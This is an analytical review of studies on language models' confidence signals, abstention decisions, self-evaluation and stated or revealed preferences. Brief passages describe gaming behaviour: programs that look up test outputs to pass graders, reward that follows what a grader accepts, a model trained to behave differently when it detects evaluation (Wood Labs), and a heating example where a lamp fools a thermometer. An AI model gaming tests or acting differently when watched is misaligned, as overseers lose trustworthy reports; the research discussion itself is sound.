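Comparing several answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) paired a correct program with an incorrect one for each programming task. They recorded the model's activity at the last token of each program and found the direction in which the pairs differed most consistently. One task asked for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and CodeLlama 7B gave a higher probability to the incorrect program, which added up the odd numbers at odd positions. Across four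 models, the direction identified correct programs better than either the program's probability or the model's stated confidence.

They also used the direction to choose among a model's own programs. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, this raised the share solved at the first attempt by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for the best earlier method. On the harder BigCodeBench it raised the share by 51.1%, although picking one of the programs at random already raised it by 32.5%. The signal that separates the candidates cannot come from the task, which is the same for all of them. It could still come from the programs' style, because the correct program in each training pair was a reference solution, and reference solutions may share a style. But style is less likely to explain the whole effect, given the results on programs the models wrote themselves.

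### What the labels contribute

A probe's labels specify only what it should output on its training examples. Many internal features could match the labels on those examples but differ from them on others.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, each with a probe attached, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy on held-out topics (0.04). After training, the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of the models' stated confidence.

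The researchers compared these estimates with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on a single option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one, right or wrong. Ana, who gives the right answer 90% and the others 6%, 3% and 1%, has a consistency of about 0.70. Carla misremembers the lesson and gives 90% to a wrong answer. If she splits the remaining 10% the same way, her consistency is also about 0.70, but her accuracy is at most 0.06.

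On arithmetic close to the training questions, the probe's estimates for one Qwen model had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics outside the probe's training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The estimates were far too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong option. In general, the further a question was from the training questions, the more the estimate followed consistency. Yax and colleagues had labelled every training example with accuracy, but calling the probe an accuracy probe would misdescribe what it measured on a new subject.

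Yax and colleagues compare the two skills to knowing oneself from the inside and from the outside. A model can learn its record on arithmetic as an observer would, but that record is of little use for medicine. On any question, though, it can use how concentrated its probabilities are on one option. This is also the best signal it has when it holds a false belief as firmly as a true one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reaches a similar result for confidence that models state in words. Yax and colleagues' training changed the models, so their results concern a signal that training helped create and may not apply to one that was already there.

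A signal of consistency is less like a desire to be right than a signal of correctness would be. If Carla firmly believed a wrong answer, the signal would be strong and would not indicate her error.

### Being right and being graded right

Labels also don't distinguish a right answer from an answer that a grader accepts. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed the tests for its task. A program that only looked up the expected output for each test would also pass, but it would fail on any other input. If the training examples contain no such programs, a direction for "correct" and a direction for "passes the tests" give the same scores, and the researchers cannot tell which one they have found. Similarly, if an answer key has no misprints, they cannot tell a direction for "correct" from one for "matches the key". The distinction matters because reinforcement learning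 rewards what the grader accepts.

To separate correctness from expected reward, researchers need cases where the two differ, and the model must have had a chance to learn that they differ. Suppose they train a model by reinforcement learning with an answer key that is always wrong about one recognisable topic, such as the boiling points of metals. They then train a probe only on topics where the key is right, and apply it to boiling points. High scores for the true answers would suggest that the signal follows correctness, while high scores for the key's answers would suggest that it follows expected reward. The probe's training must exclude boiling points because, if the model's activity carried both kinds of information, a probe trained on them could learn either one, depending on how the answers were labelled.

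The findings about consistency create another problem for this test. After such training, the model would reliably give the key's answers about boiling points, so a signal of consistency would also be high for those answers. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the model read prewritten answers, some true and some matching the key, much as Jiang and colleagues had Qwen read finished programs. They would also have to check that the model still stored the true boiling points, because otherwise it could recognise only the key's answers as right.

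Nobody in these studies ran that test, but two results from *The Value Axis* bear on it. In the first, the value axis rose on the word that training had favoured from a list that included "dolphin" and "accordion". No word on the list was the correct one to choose, so at least in this case, the signal followed what training had rewarded. Jiang and colleagues also built a value axis for a larger model that other researchers had trained to treat any mention of Wood Labs, a fictional company, as a sign that it was being evaluated. On ordinary coding questions, the axis was higher under a Wood Labs prompt than under a deployment prompt, by about 0.7 standard deviations at one layer. The original model, without that training, showed almost no difference.

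The model might associate evaluation with reward, in which case the signal would reflect being graded as well as being right. But the model was also trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code during evaluations, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this gave evaluations a clearer standard of success. Testing a model trained to add the annotations only in deployment would help decide between these explanations. If the signal were still higher under the Wood Labs prompt, the clearer standard could not be the reason.

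## Whether models act on their confidence

Even an accurate confidence signal might have no effect on what a model does. A good way to test for an effect is to look at which questions the model declines to answer, because a model that uses its confidence should decline those where its confidence is lowest. If models do this, their confidence helps to guide their behaviour. Whether that makes confidence a motive depends on what else affects the choice to answer or decline.

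### Answering and abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment that used 1,000 factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options for each question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, after using separate questions to rescale the probabilities so that they matched the model's accuracy as closely as possible.

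In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase was a far better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

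The researchers estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. They treat this as its decision threshold, above which it answers, though the change from abstaining to answering was gradual. GPT-4o was also not very selective about when it abstained. In a later study with 2,000 questions from the same source, Kumaran found that it abstained on 84.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong, but also on 65.1% of those it had got right.

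The third phase required access to a model's internal activity, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B. On questions where it could abstain, they recorded its activity at the last token of the prompt, just before it responded. For each question they computed a margin, the probability of the most likely of the four answers minus the probability of abstaining. They averaged the activity over 25 questions with a large margin and over 25 with a small one, and used the difference between the averages as a direction for steering.

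Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. It abstained on 66.5% when the researchers subtracted the direction at full strength, and on 7.0% when they added it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the direction subtracted and 53.7% with it added, as one would expect if adding it made Gemma answer questions it would otherwise have skipped.

They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention passed through each of two possible intermediate steps. The first, which they call confidence redistribution, was a shift of probability from abstaining to the best answer. The second was a change in policy, meaning a change in how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence. Each unit of steering moved the margin by 0.107, and each unit of margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product,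 about 0.55, is the effect through confidence redistribution, or 67.1% of the total effect of 0.82. The change in policy accounted for 26.2%.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to judge silently how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer only if that probability exceeded a stated threshold. They raised the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected its choices about as strongly as the threshold did. It could therefore answer or abstain at the same level of confidence, depending on the instruction.

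GPT-4o only loosely followed the instruction to abstain when its confidence was below the threshold. At 80% confidence, it should have abstained only when the threshold was above 80%, but the fitted curve shows it abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. The most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so by that measure of confidence GPT-4o should not have abstained on any of them.

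### Working out the cost of a mistake

The threshold has a standard interpretation in decision theory. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and let U_correct, U_wrong and U_abstain be the values, or utilities, of the three possible results. Answering is better on average when

p × U_correct + (1 − p) × U_wrong > U_abstain

which is the same as saying that p is greater than

T = (U_abstain − U_wrong) / (U_correct − U_wrong)

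Suppose that abstaining is worth 0, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −k. Then the best confidence threshold for answering is T = k / (1 + k), so k = T / (1 − T). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold. For GPT-4o, T = 0.77 gives k = 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3, so it behaved as if a wrong answer were 3.3 times as bad as a right answer was good. The table shows k for the three models whose thresholds Kumaran and colleagues report.

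| Model | Abstained when free to do so | Estimated threshold | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.6 |

Confidence supplies only p in this calculation. If GPT-4o and Gemma were both 60% confident in an answer, GPT-4o would usually abstain and Gemma would usually answer. Like Ana and Ben, they would act differently on the same estimate. Any valuation in these models is therefore in the threshold, and measuring confidence doesn't determine the threshold. *UtilityBench* (2026) likewise notes that anyone who bases practical decisions on confidence has to specify how bad each possible outcome would be.

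Even the threshold shows only the ratio of the penalty for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes τ the confidence threshold for answering. With τ at 0.77, a right answer earns 0.23 and a wrong one loses 0.77. These stakes are less than a quarter of those in the example above, but the threshold is the same. An agent that hardly cares about being right and one that cares about nothing else could therefore both abstain below 77% confidence.

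The figure of 3.3 also assumes that the model chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, that right and wrong answers have the same values for every question, and that the researchers' rescaled probabilities match the estimates the model actually uses. The confidence that models state in words when asked is another possible measure of those estimates. It correlated only weakly with the rescaled probabilities (at about 0.3 to 0.4), but each measure helped to predict abstention when the other was already known.

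The estimated threshold changes with the variables included in the fit. The 77% comes from a fit that includes the question's difficulty. In the researchers' simplest fit, which uses only confidence (c), the log-odds of abstaining are 2.746 − 4.871c. Abstaining and answering are then equally likely when c is 2.746 / 4.871, or about 56%, which makes k only about 1.3.

The warning in the prompt could also explain much of the abstention. In the first phase the model had to pick one of the four options, so its probabilities assumed that one of them was right. The second-phase prompt warned that this might be false. Suppose GPT-4o took this to mean a 30% chance that no option was right. A first-phase confidence of 77% would then amount to a 0.7 × 77% = 54% chance of being right, and k would be about 1.2. GPT-4o would then have weighed mistakes only slightly more heavily than right answers, and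 abstained so much mainly because the warning lowered its confidence.

The prompt's advice to be safe rather than sorry presumably raised the threshold too, since it means treating mistakes as worse than missed answers. Kumaran and colleagues did not repeat the second phase without that advice, so the size of its effect is unknown. The advice cannot fully explain the threshold, because models given the same prompt abstained at very different rates. A Llama model that the researchers tested and then left out of their analyses abstained on only 4% of the questions. The researchers think these differences probably arise because some models implicitly treat mistakes as worse than others do, but they leave open why.

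### Stated costs and wording

If the confidence a model needs before it answers reflects how bad a mistake is, that threshold should change with the penalty for mistakes. Wang and colleagues told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, and varied λ from 0.1 to 100. Over that range, the threshold should rise from 9% to 99%. On very hard questions, where most answers were wrong, the models kept answering nearly every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

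The models' stated confidence still contained useful information. When the researchers ignored the models' own choices and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence, scores improved. For GPT-5-mini, the average score under high penalties, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The researchers supplied the penalty for mistakes and the rule for acting on the model's estimate.

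Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that models had trouble deciding when to answer partly because the task combines several skills. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing could never be worse than answering. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers offered the same payoffs in a gamble with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. Using separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs also helped, especially when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. So these models could reason about payoffs, but often did not apply that reasoning to their own answers.

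Moon compared how scoring and wording affect abstention. The prompts used a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models. With t at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often when abstaining earned more points.

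Moon also trained one model to abstain when its estimated chance of being right was below the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the model answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words, it answered more than 93%. Neither this request nor the instruction to abstain mentions a penalty. If the abstention rate reflects how much the model minds being wrong, then the request for short replies must have changed how much it minds.

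These results show that a model's abstention rate is a poor measure of any valuations it has. They don't rule out valuations, since the wording of a choice also sways people. The results may understate what larger models can do, because most of Moon's models were small. Moon reports that four frontier models in a study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as t rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, even those four scored less than they would have by abstaining every time.

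### What the steering changed

The steering experiment is the main evidence that confidence causes abstention rather than just predicting it. However, Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction from the margin between answering and abstaining, and a small margin means only that the model was close to abstaining. One group of questions had higher average confidence than the other (0.64 versus 0.29), but it also had a lower average probability of abstaining (0.12 versus 0.27). The direction may therefore reflect an inclination to answer as well as confidence in the answer.

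The mediation analysis cannot separate the two, because it measures confidence by the margin. Gemma always gave the response to which it assigned the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. A change in the margin is therefore very close to the change in behaviour it is meant to explain.

Suppose that Gemma gives 30% to its best answer, 35% to the other three answers together and 35% to abstaining, so it abstains. Suppose also that steering only halves the weight on abstaining. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, the best answer rises to 36%, the other three rise to 42% together, and abstaining falls to 21%. Gemma now answers, and its measured confidence has risen by six points. But the relative probabilities of the four answers have not changed, and the best answer still has 46% of their total. The analysis would count this as a redistribution of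 confidence, although it could equally well be a lower tendency to abstain.

The fourth phase gives another reason for doubt. When the prompt contained a threshold, the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the four answers already reflected it. Those probabilities predicted whether GPT-4o would abstain almost as well alone as they did together with the threshold. The researchers conclude that confidence measured at that stage is a product of the decision, so they rely on confidence from the first phase, when models could not abstain. But they took the steering direction from the second phase, when Gemma could abstain. They chose that phase to capture confidence as Gemma was using it to choose, so the direction probably captures part of the choice too.

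One remedy would be to build the direction from activity in the first phase, which cannot contain a preference between answering and abstaining because Gemma had no option to abstain. Another would be to keep the existing direction and reverse the instruction, telling Gemma to pick option 5 when it is sure of the answer and otherwise to give its best guess. Adding the direction should then make Gemma pick option 5 more often if the direction carries confidence, and less often if it carries an inclination to give one of the four answers.

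The second result would fit the view that monitoring already involves motivation. On that view, one state can both register that an answer is good and push towards giving it, so its supporters would expect a direction that mixes the two. The evidence so far leans against a complete mixture, because confidence from the first phase predicted later choices alongside the threshold the researchers set. Confidence therefore very likely contributes to abstention in these models. But the 67.1% figure suggests much more certainty than there is about how much of the drop from 66.5% to 7.0% is due to confidence.

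### Judging an answer after giving it

A model can withhold an answer when its confidence is low. If its confidence is low after it has answered, it can also retract the answer, which looks more like dissatisfaction with a mistake. Whether a model can retract an answer in this way depends on where its confidence comes from.

In a first-order system, one signal both selects the answer and determines how confident the system is in it. A first-order model that always gives its most probable answer can be unsure of that answer, but it can never rate another one higher. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after it is complete and may reject it. The difference resembles the one between recalling a name and recognising it. Someone may say the wrong name for an actor and know it is wrong when she hears it.

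Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such a process in Gemma 3 27B. They showed Gemma a trivia question with its own answer and asked it to state its confidence. Activity at a token can depend only on the text up to that point, so activity at the line break right after the answer cannot reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. Steering at the line break still raised or lowered Gemma's rating. When the researchers replaced the activity there with activity from a question on which Gemma had been less confident, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed.

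This suggests that Gemma evaluates its answer before anyone asks it to, and retrieves that evaluation later. The evaluation also reflects more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the last token before the answer, the position used in the abstention study, had no effect on stated confidence. The activity that makes Gemma abstain may therefore differ from the activity behind the confidence it reports, but this is only a hint because the two studies used different tasks and directions.

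In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the same evaluation helps Gemma find its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. It then judged whether each answer was correct and answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had accepted. Its accuracy rose to 79.2% in the second round.

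A probe at the line break predicted, with an AUROC of 0.986, whether Gemma would accept its answer. The best combination of behavioural measures, which included stated confidence and whether the answer was right, reached 0.908. The gap was wider for wrong answers alone, where the probe reached 0.958 and the behavioural measures 0.715. These figures measure success in predicting Gemma's verdict, which was often mistaken, rather than accuracy in finding errors.

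The probe also partly predicted which corrections would succeed. Of 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third became right. The probe distinguished these from the failures with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural measures did no better than chance, at 0.475. The Gemma result is weak, but a smaller Qwen model gave a clearer one, with 0.774 for the probe and 0.568 for behaviour. The activity at the line break apparently contains some information about whether the model can give a better answer.

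The patching experiment described at the beginning indicates that activity at the line break can drive the verdict, although erasing that activity alone did not worsen Gemma's performance. The line break does seem to contribute something beyond the last token of the answer, because Gemma did worse when the researchers erased both than when they erased only the last token. At one layer, its d′ was 0.31 with both erased and 0.82 with only the last token erased.

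These findings make a first-order account of Gemma hard to maintain. They also fit the view that monitoring involves motivation, in which a state registers an error and prompts its correction. But the researchers prompted Gemma to check its answer and then to answer again, so the evaluation could influence what Gemma did at each step without being its reason for taking the step. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may use the same signal to abandon a line of thought without being asked. That would be better evidence of a motive, but they have not tested it.

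Gemma evaluates its answers automatically, but this doesn't show that it cares about them. The study of stated confidence compares the evaluation to factual recall, in which a model that reads the name of a person or place retrieves many facts about it, whether or not it will need them. Gemma was also better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than at rejecting its own. Its d′ was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from elsewhere and 5.08 for unrelated ones. This is unsurprising, since a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it rates as most plausible. But it suggests that the signal measures how well an answer fits a question, whoever gave the answer.

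### Beliefs also cause action

Suppose an experimenter could make people more or less sure that it was going to rain, and the people she made surer took umbrellas sixty percentage points more often. She would have good evidence that a belief about rain causes people to carry umbrellas, but no evidence that the belief is a desire. The same belief would lead people who enjoyed getting wet to leave their umbrellas at home.

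*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with much the same structure on language models. The researchers gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is New York according to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and then asked for the capital. While a model reasoned, they measured how often they could decode "Paris" or "New York" from its internal activity. They could decode the false answer more often when the statement was attributed to a reliable source than to an anonymous Reddit post. When they amplified one of the two answers inside the model, the model gave that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

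After such an intervention, a model can name New York as the capital of France without wanting it to be the capital. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the amplified state a belief because it guides what the model does, and they do not require the model to hold it true. A critic could say that they amplified an answer rather than a belief, and the same doubt applies to steering abstention. Under either description, the state can affect the model's behaviour without the model having any desire about France.

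The causal experiments show that these signals help determine whether a model answers, what confidence it reports and whether it stands by what it said, so they are unlike a barometer, which only measures. In Nelson and Narens's terms, they are involved in control as well as monitoring. But epistemic and conative states both cause action, usually together, so showing that a signal causes action does not show which kind it is. The damage caused by removing value neurons does not show this either, because a system can fail for lack of information as well as for lack of a goal.

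The threshold is a better candidate for a motive than confidence, because it determines what the model does with a given estimate and differs between models given the same prompt. But nobody in these studies has found a threshold inside a model. The researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's choices, and Kumaran and colleagues say that their account makes no claim about how the network carries out the comparison. A reductionist can accept the threshold as a summary of behaviour, but a realist would have to find the part of the network that sets it before treating it as a goal.

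Even finding a confidence threshold inside a network would not show why the model acts on it. Three quiz contestants may all stay silent when they are less than 77% confident, one because she wants to win, another because she dreads looking foolish, and a third because the host told everyone not to guess. Their behavior would differ only once the quiz ended or the host left the room.

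## What evidence of wanting an outcome would look like

A larger prize would help tell those three contestants apart. It might persuade the one who wants to win to risk an answer at 60% confidence. It would have less effect on the one who dreads looking foolish, and none on the one who is only obeying the host. A larger prize doesn't make any of them more confident, so a change in what they do must come from how much they value the prize. To get the same kind of evidence that a language model wants an outcome, researchers would change something that matters only to a system with that want, without changing its chance of success, and see whether its behavior changes.

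### Worth and likelihood

Suppose a system can try for outcome A, with a 0.6 chance of success, or outcome B, with a 0.9 chance. If only expected success guides the system, it always picks B. If it weighs worth by probability, it compares 0.6 × V(A) with 0.9 × V(B), where V is how much an outcome is worth to it, and picks A when

V(A) / V(B) > 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

The table shows what each kind of system picks as A changes. B always has a 0.9 chance and a worth of 1, so its chance times worth is 0.90.

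| Chance of A | Worth of A | Chance × worth of A | Pick if worth counts | Pick if only success counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | B | B |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 | B | B |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.20 | A | B |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.80 | B | B |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | A | A |

The two systems differ only in the third row, where A is worth twice as much as before but is no more likely. The first test for wanting is therefore to change an outcome's worth while keeping the likelihood of success fixed. The second test is to change the likelihood while keeping the worth fixed. A system with only a correctness signal can pass the second test, as the last row shows, but that test is a useful check on the first. A system that picks whatever sounds most impressive would choose A in both the third and fourth rows, while a system that weighs worth and likelihood would return to B in the fourth.

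A system that picks B may still want something. Ana, for example, wants only to be right, and she would pick B in the first four rows because being right is worth the same to her either way. The point at which a system switches, like the confidence threshold, shows only how much one outcome is worth to it relative to another.

The source of the values also matters. If the prompt assigns two points to A and one to B, a model may pick A because it was instructed to earn points and can easily work out which option earns more. A bookmaker's clerk can work out a customer's best bet without wanting the customer to win. The first test is strongest when nothing in the prompt indicates which outcome to prefer.

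### Blocked routes and broken thermometers

A third test is to block one means to an outcome and see whether the system tries another. Someone who wants to be home for dinner will take a bus if the train is cancelled, but someone who takes the train only out of habit may not. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the more likely explanation.

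One way to test whether a system wants an outcome is to block its usual means of reaching it and see whether it finds another. The other means has to be new to the system, because training could have taught it separate habits, such as one for taking trains and another for taking buses. Failure would not settle the question either, because a system might want the outcome but be unable to work out another way to get it.

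In the fourth test, being judged correct and bringing about the outcome require different actions. Imagine that a model runs a building's heating and its developers grade it by a single thermometer, which is stuck at 12 degrees and will move only if something heats it directly. The model can repair the boiler, which will warm the rooms but not change the reading, or it can point a lamp at the thermometer to raise the reading. Repairing the boiler would be evidence that it was working towards warm rooms. Using the lamp would not rule out that it wanted an outcome, because a high reading is also a state of the world. This test helps to identify what a system is working towards, once there is other evidence that it is working towards something.

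### Preferences that models state

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that language models rank outcomes in the world. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. They then gave each outcome a utility, u, so that the probability of picking outcome i over outcome j rises with u_i − u_j. The choices were consistent enough for the utilities to fit them well, and the fit improved with model size, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) also notes. They also included lotteries, and the larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

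This appears to meet the first two tests, but the models only named the outcomes they preferred, and their choices had no consequences. A critic can rank films without wanting to see any of them again, and a model might likewise rank outcomes without wanting any of them.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, questioned whether the rankings are even coherent. They took 100 of the outcomes and used a model to write three better and three worse versions of each, keeping only sets whose order another model could reconstruct. They then compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model that ranks outcomes by their worth should never become less likely to choose an outcome when that outcome gets better. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the comparisons, and in 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher in both conditions,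 at 54.1% and 74.3%, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows with size.

The standard is strict, because one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a score of 58.6% would mean that only about 8.5% of them went the wrong way. The results therefore count against a precise ranking but are compatible with a noisy one.

A more damaging criticism is that these preferences don't seem to motivate anything, as the experiment in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the choice experiment with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary contest. They told the models that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome,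 such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcome.

The judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred entries written after a plea for effort 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better entries and the judges could recognize them. Wider gaps in utility made no difference, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 human lives than when no outcome was stated. This experiment comes close to meeting the conditions of the first test, and the models failed it. The main doubt is again whether they believed the offer.

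One comparison condition is harder to reconcile with the idea that outcomes don't affect how these models behave. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful if the entry won, the judges preferred that entry to one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid. The mention of harm may have triggered something like a partial refusal, or the models may have been trying to prevent the harmful outcome. Having the sponsor fund the cause only if the entry lost would help distinguish these explanations. A partial refusal should still make the writing worse, while a model trying to prevent the harm should write better.

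Stated preferences may also be the wrong evidence to use. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and estimated from their choices how they traded one outcome against another. These estimates described the models' actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. This is partly to be expected, because the estimates were based on choices, but it means a model could fail Zhou and Ackerman's test and still have valuations of another kind.

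### Money, futility and punishment

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that incentives affect which tasks models choose. They asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion. The ratings were stable when repeated (correlation 0.88). In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher.

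The models also rated five components of their motivation. Interest, challenge and value formed one factor, which the researchers call "want", and mastery and lack of fear formed another, which they call "able". These correspond roughly to worth and likelihood. Each factor helped to predict overall motivation when the other was known, and "want" had the larger weight. If the overall rating reflected only expected success, it should have depended on "able" alone. However, the two factors had a correlation of 0.66, and all the ratings were self-reports.

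In the choice experiment, models chose one of two tasks more often when they were promised $1,000 for completing it. This is the first test, because the money doesn't make the task easier. Models strongly avoided a task when the prompt said that it was probably too difficult for them and that their effort would make no real difference. This is close to the second test, but the prompt lowers the value of trying as well as the chance of success.

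The effect of threats suggests a different explanation. Models chose a task more often when the prompt attached a punishment to it. A system that minded punishment should, other things equal, have chosen the other task, which carried no threat. Perhaps the models treated any mention of stakes as a sign that the user wanted that task done. That would also explain the effect of money, which a model can't spend. Incentives had mixed effects on how well the models worked, although describing a task as meaningless in the prompt reliably made the work worse.

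Some of the models' ratings seem to repeat what people say about themselves. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do. Their ratings correlated at 0.47 with how motivated people expected a typical human to be, and at 0.39 with what people expected of an AI system. Nahum and colleagues studied only reports and behaviour, and do not claim that motivation exists as a state inside the models.

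### A direction that ranks tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and a larger Qwen model choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to estimate a utility for each task, and trained a probe to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the probe's scores in Gemma correlated with the utilities at 0.87. The researchers then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations on the text of one task and subtracted it on the text of the other. Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they swapped the signs. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* requires any state that evaluates something to motivate a fitting action, and the direction therefore meets this condition.

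When the prompt included "you adore cheese", tasks about cheese scored higher on the probe and the models chose them more often. This is a version of the first test applied to tasks. The added words make cheese more attractive without making the model better at writing about it, so expected success can't easily explain the change.

But the preference came from the prompt. When Gemma was given an evil persona, the direction scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing its usual order. It seems to rank tasks by the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. That is more than a correctness signal does, but a single line in the prompt can reverse the ranking.

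The same direction in Gemma also separated true statements from false ones, though Gilg and colleagues had trained it only on choices between tasks. Jiang and colleagues, however, found partly separate axes for confidence and approval in a smaller Qwen model. If truth and preference share a direction in Gemma, a probe for one will pick up some of the other. A researcher who found a direction for correctness might then have found part of a preference ranking, and could not rule this out from the probe's accuracy.

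### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a wider set of directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text. This gave them a direction for each emotion concept, such as "blissful" or "desperate". They stress that these directions do not show that the model feels anything.

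To measure the model's preferences, researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

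The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering toward "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering toward "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had picked half the time against a rival would now be picked about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation.

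These directions rank activities, most of which have no right answer, so the directions are not just measures of success. But the model only had to answer A or B, as in the experiments on stated preferences, and never did what it chose. The steering also changed how the model represented an activity, rather than what the activity would bring about. It may have worked as a false description would, by making fraud seem more pleasant than it is.

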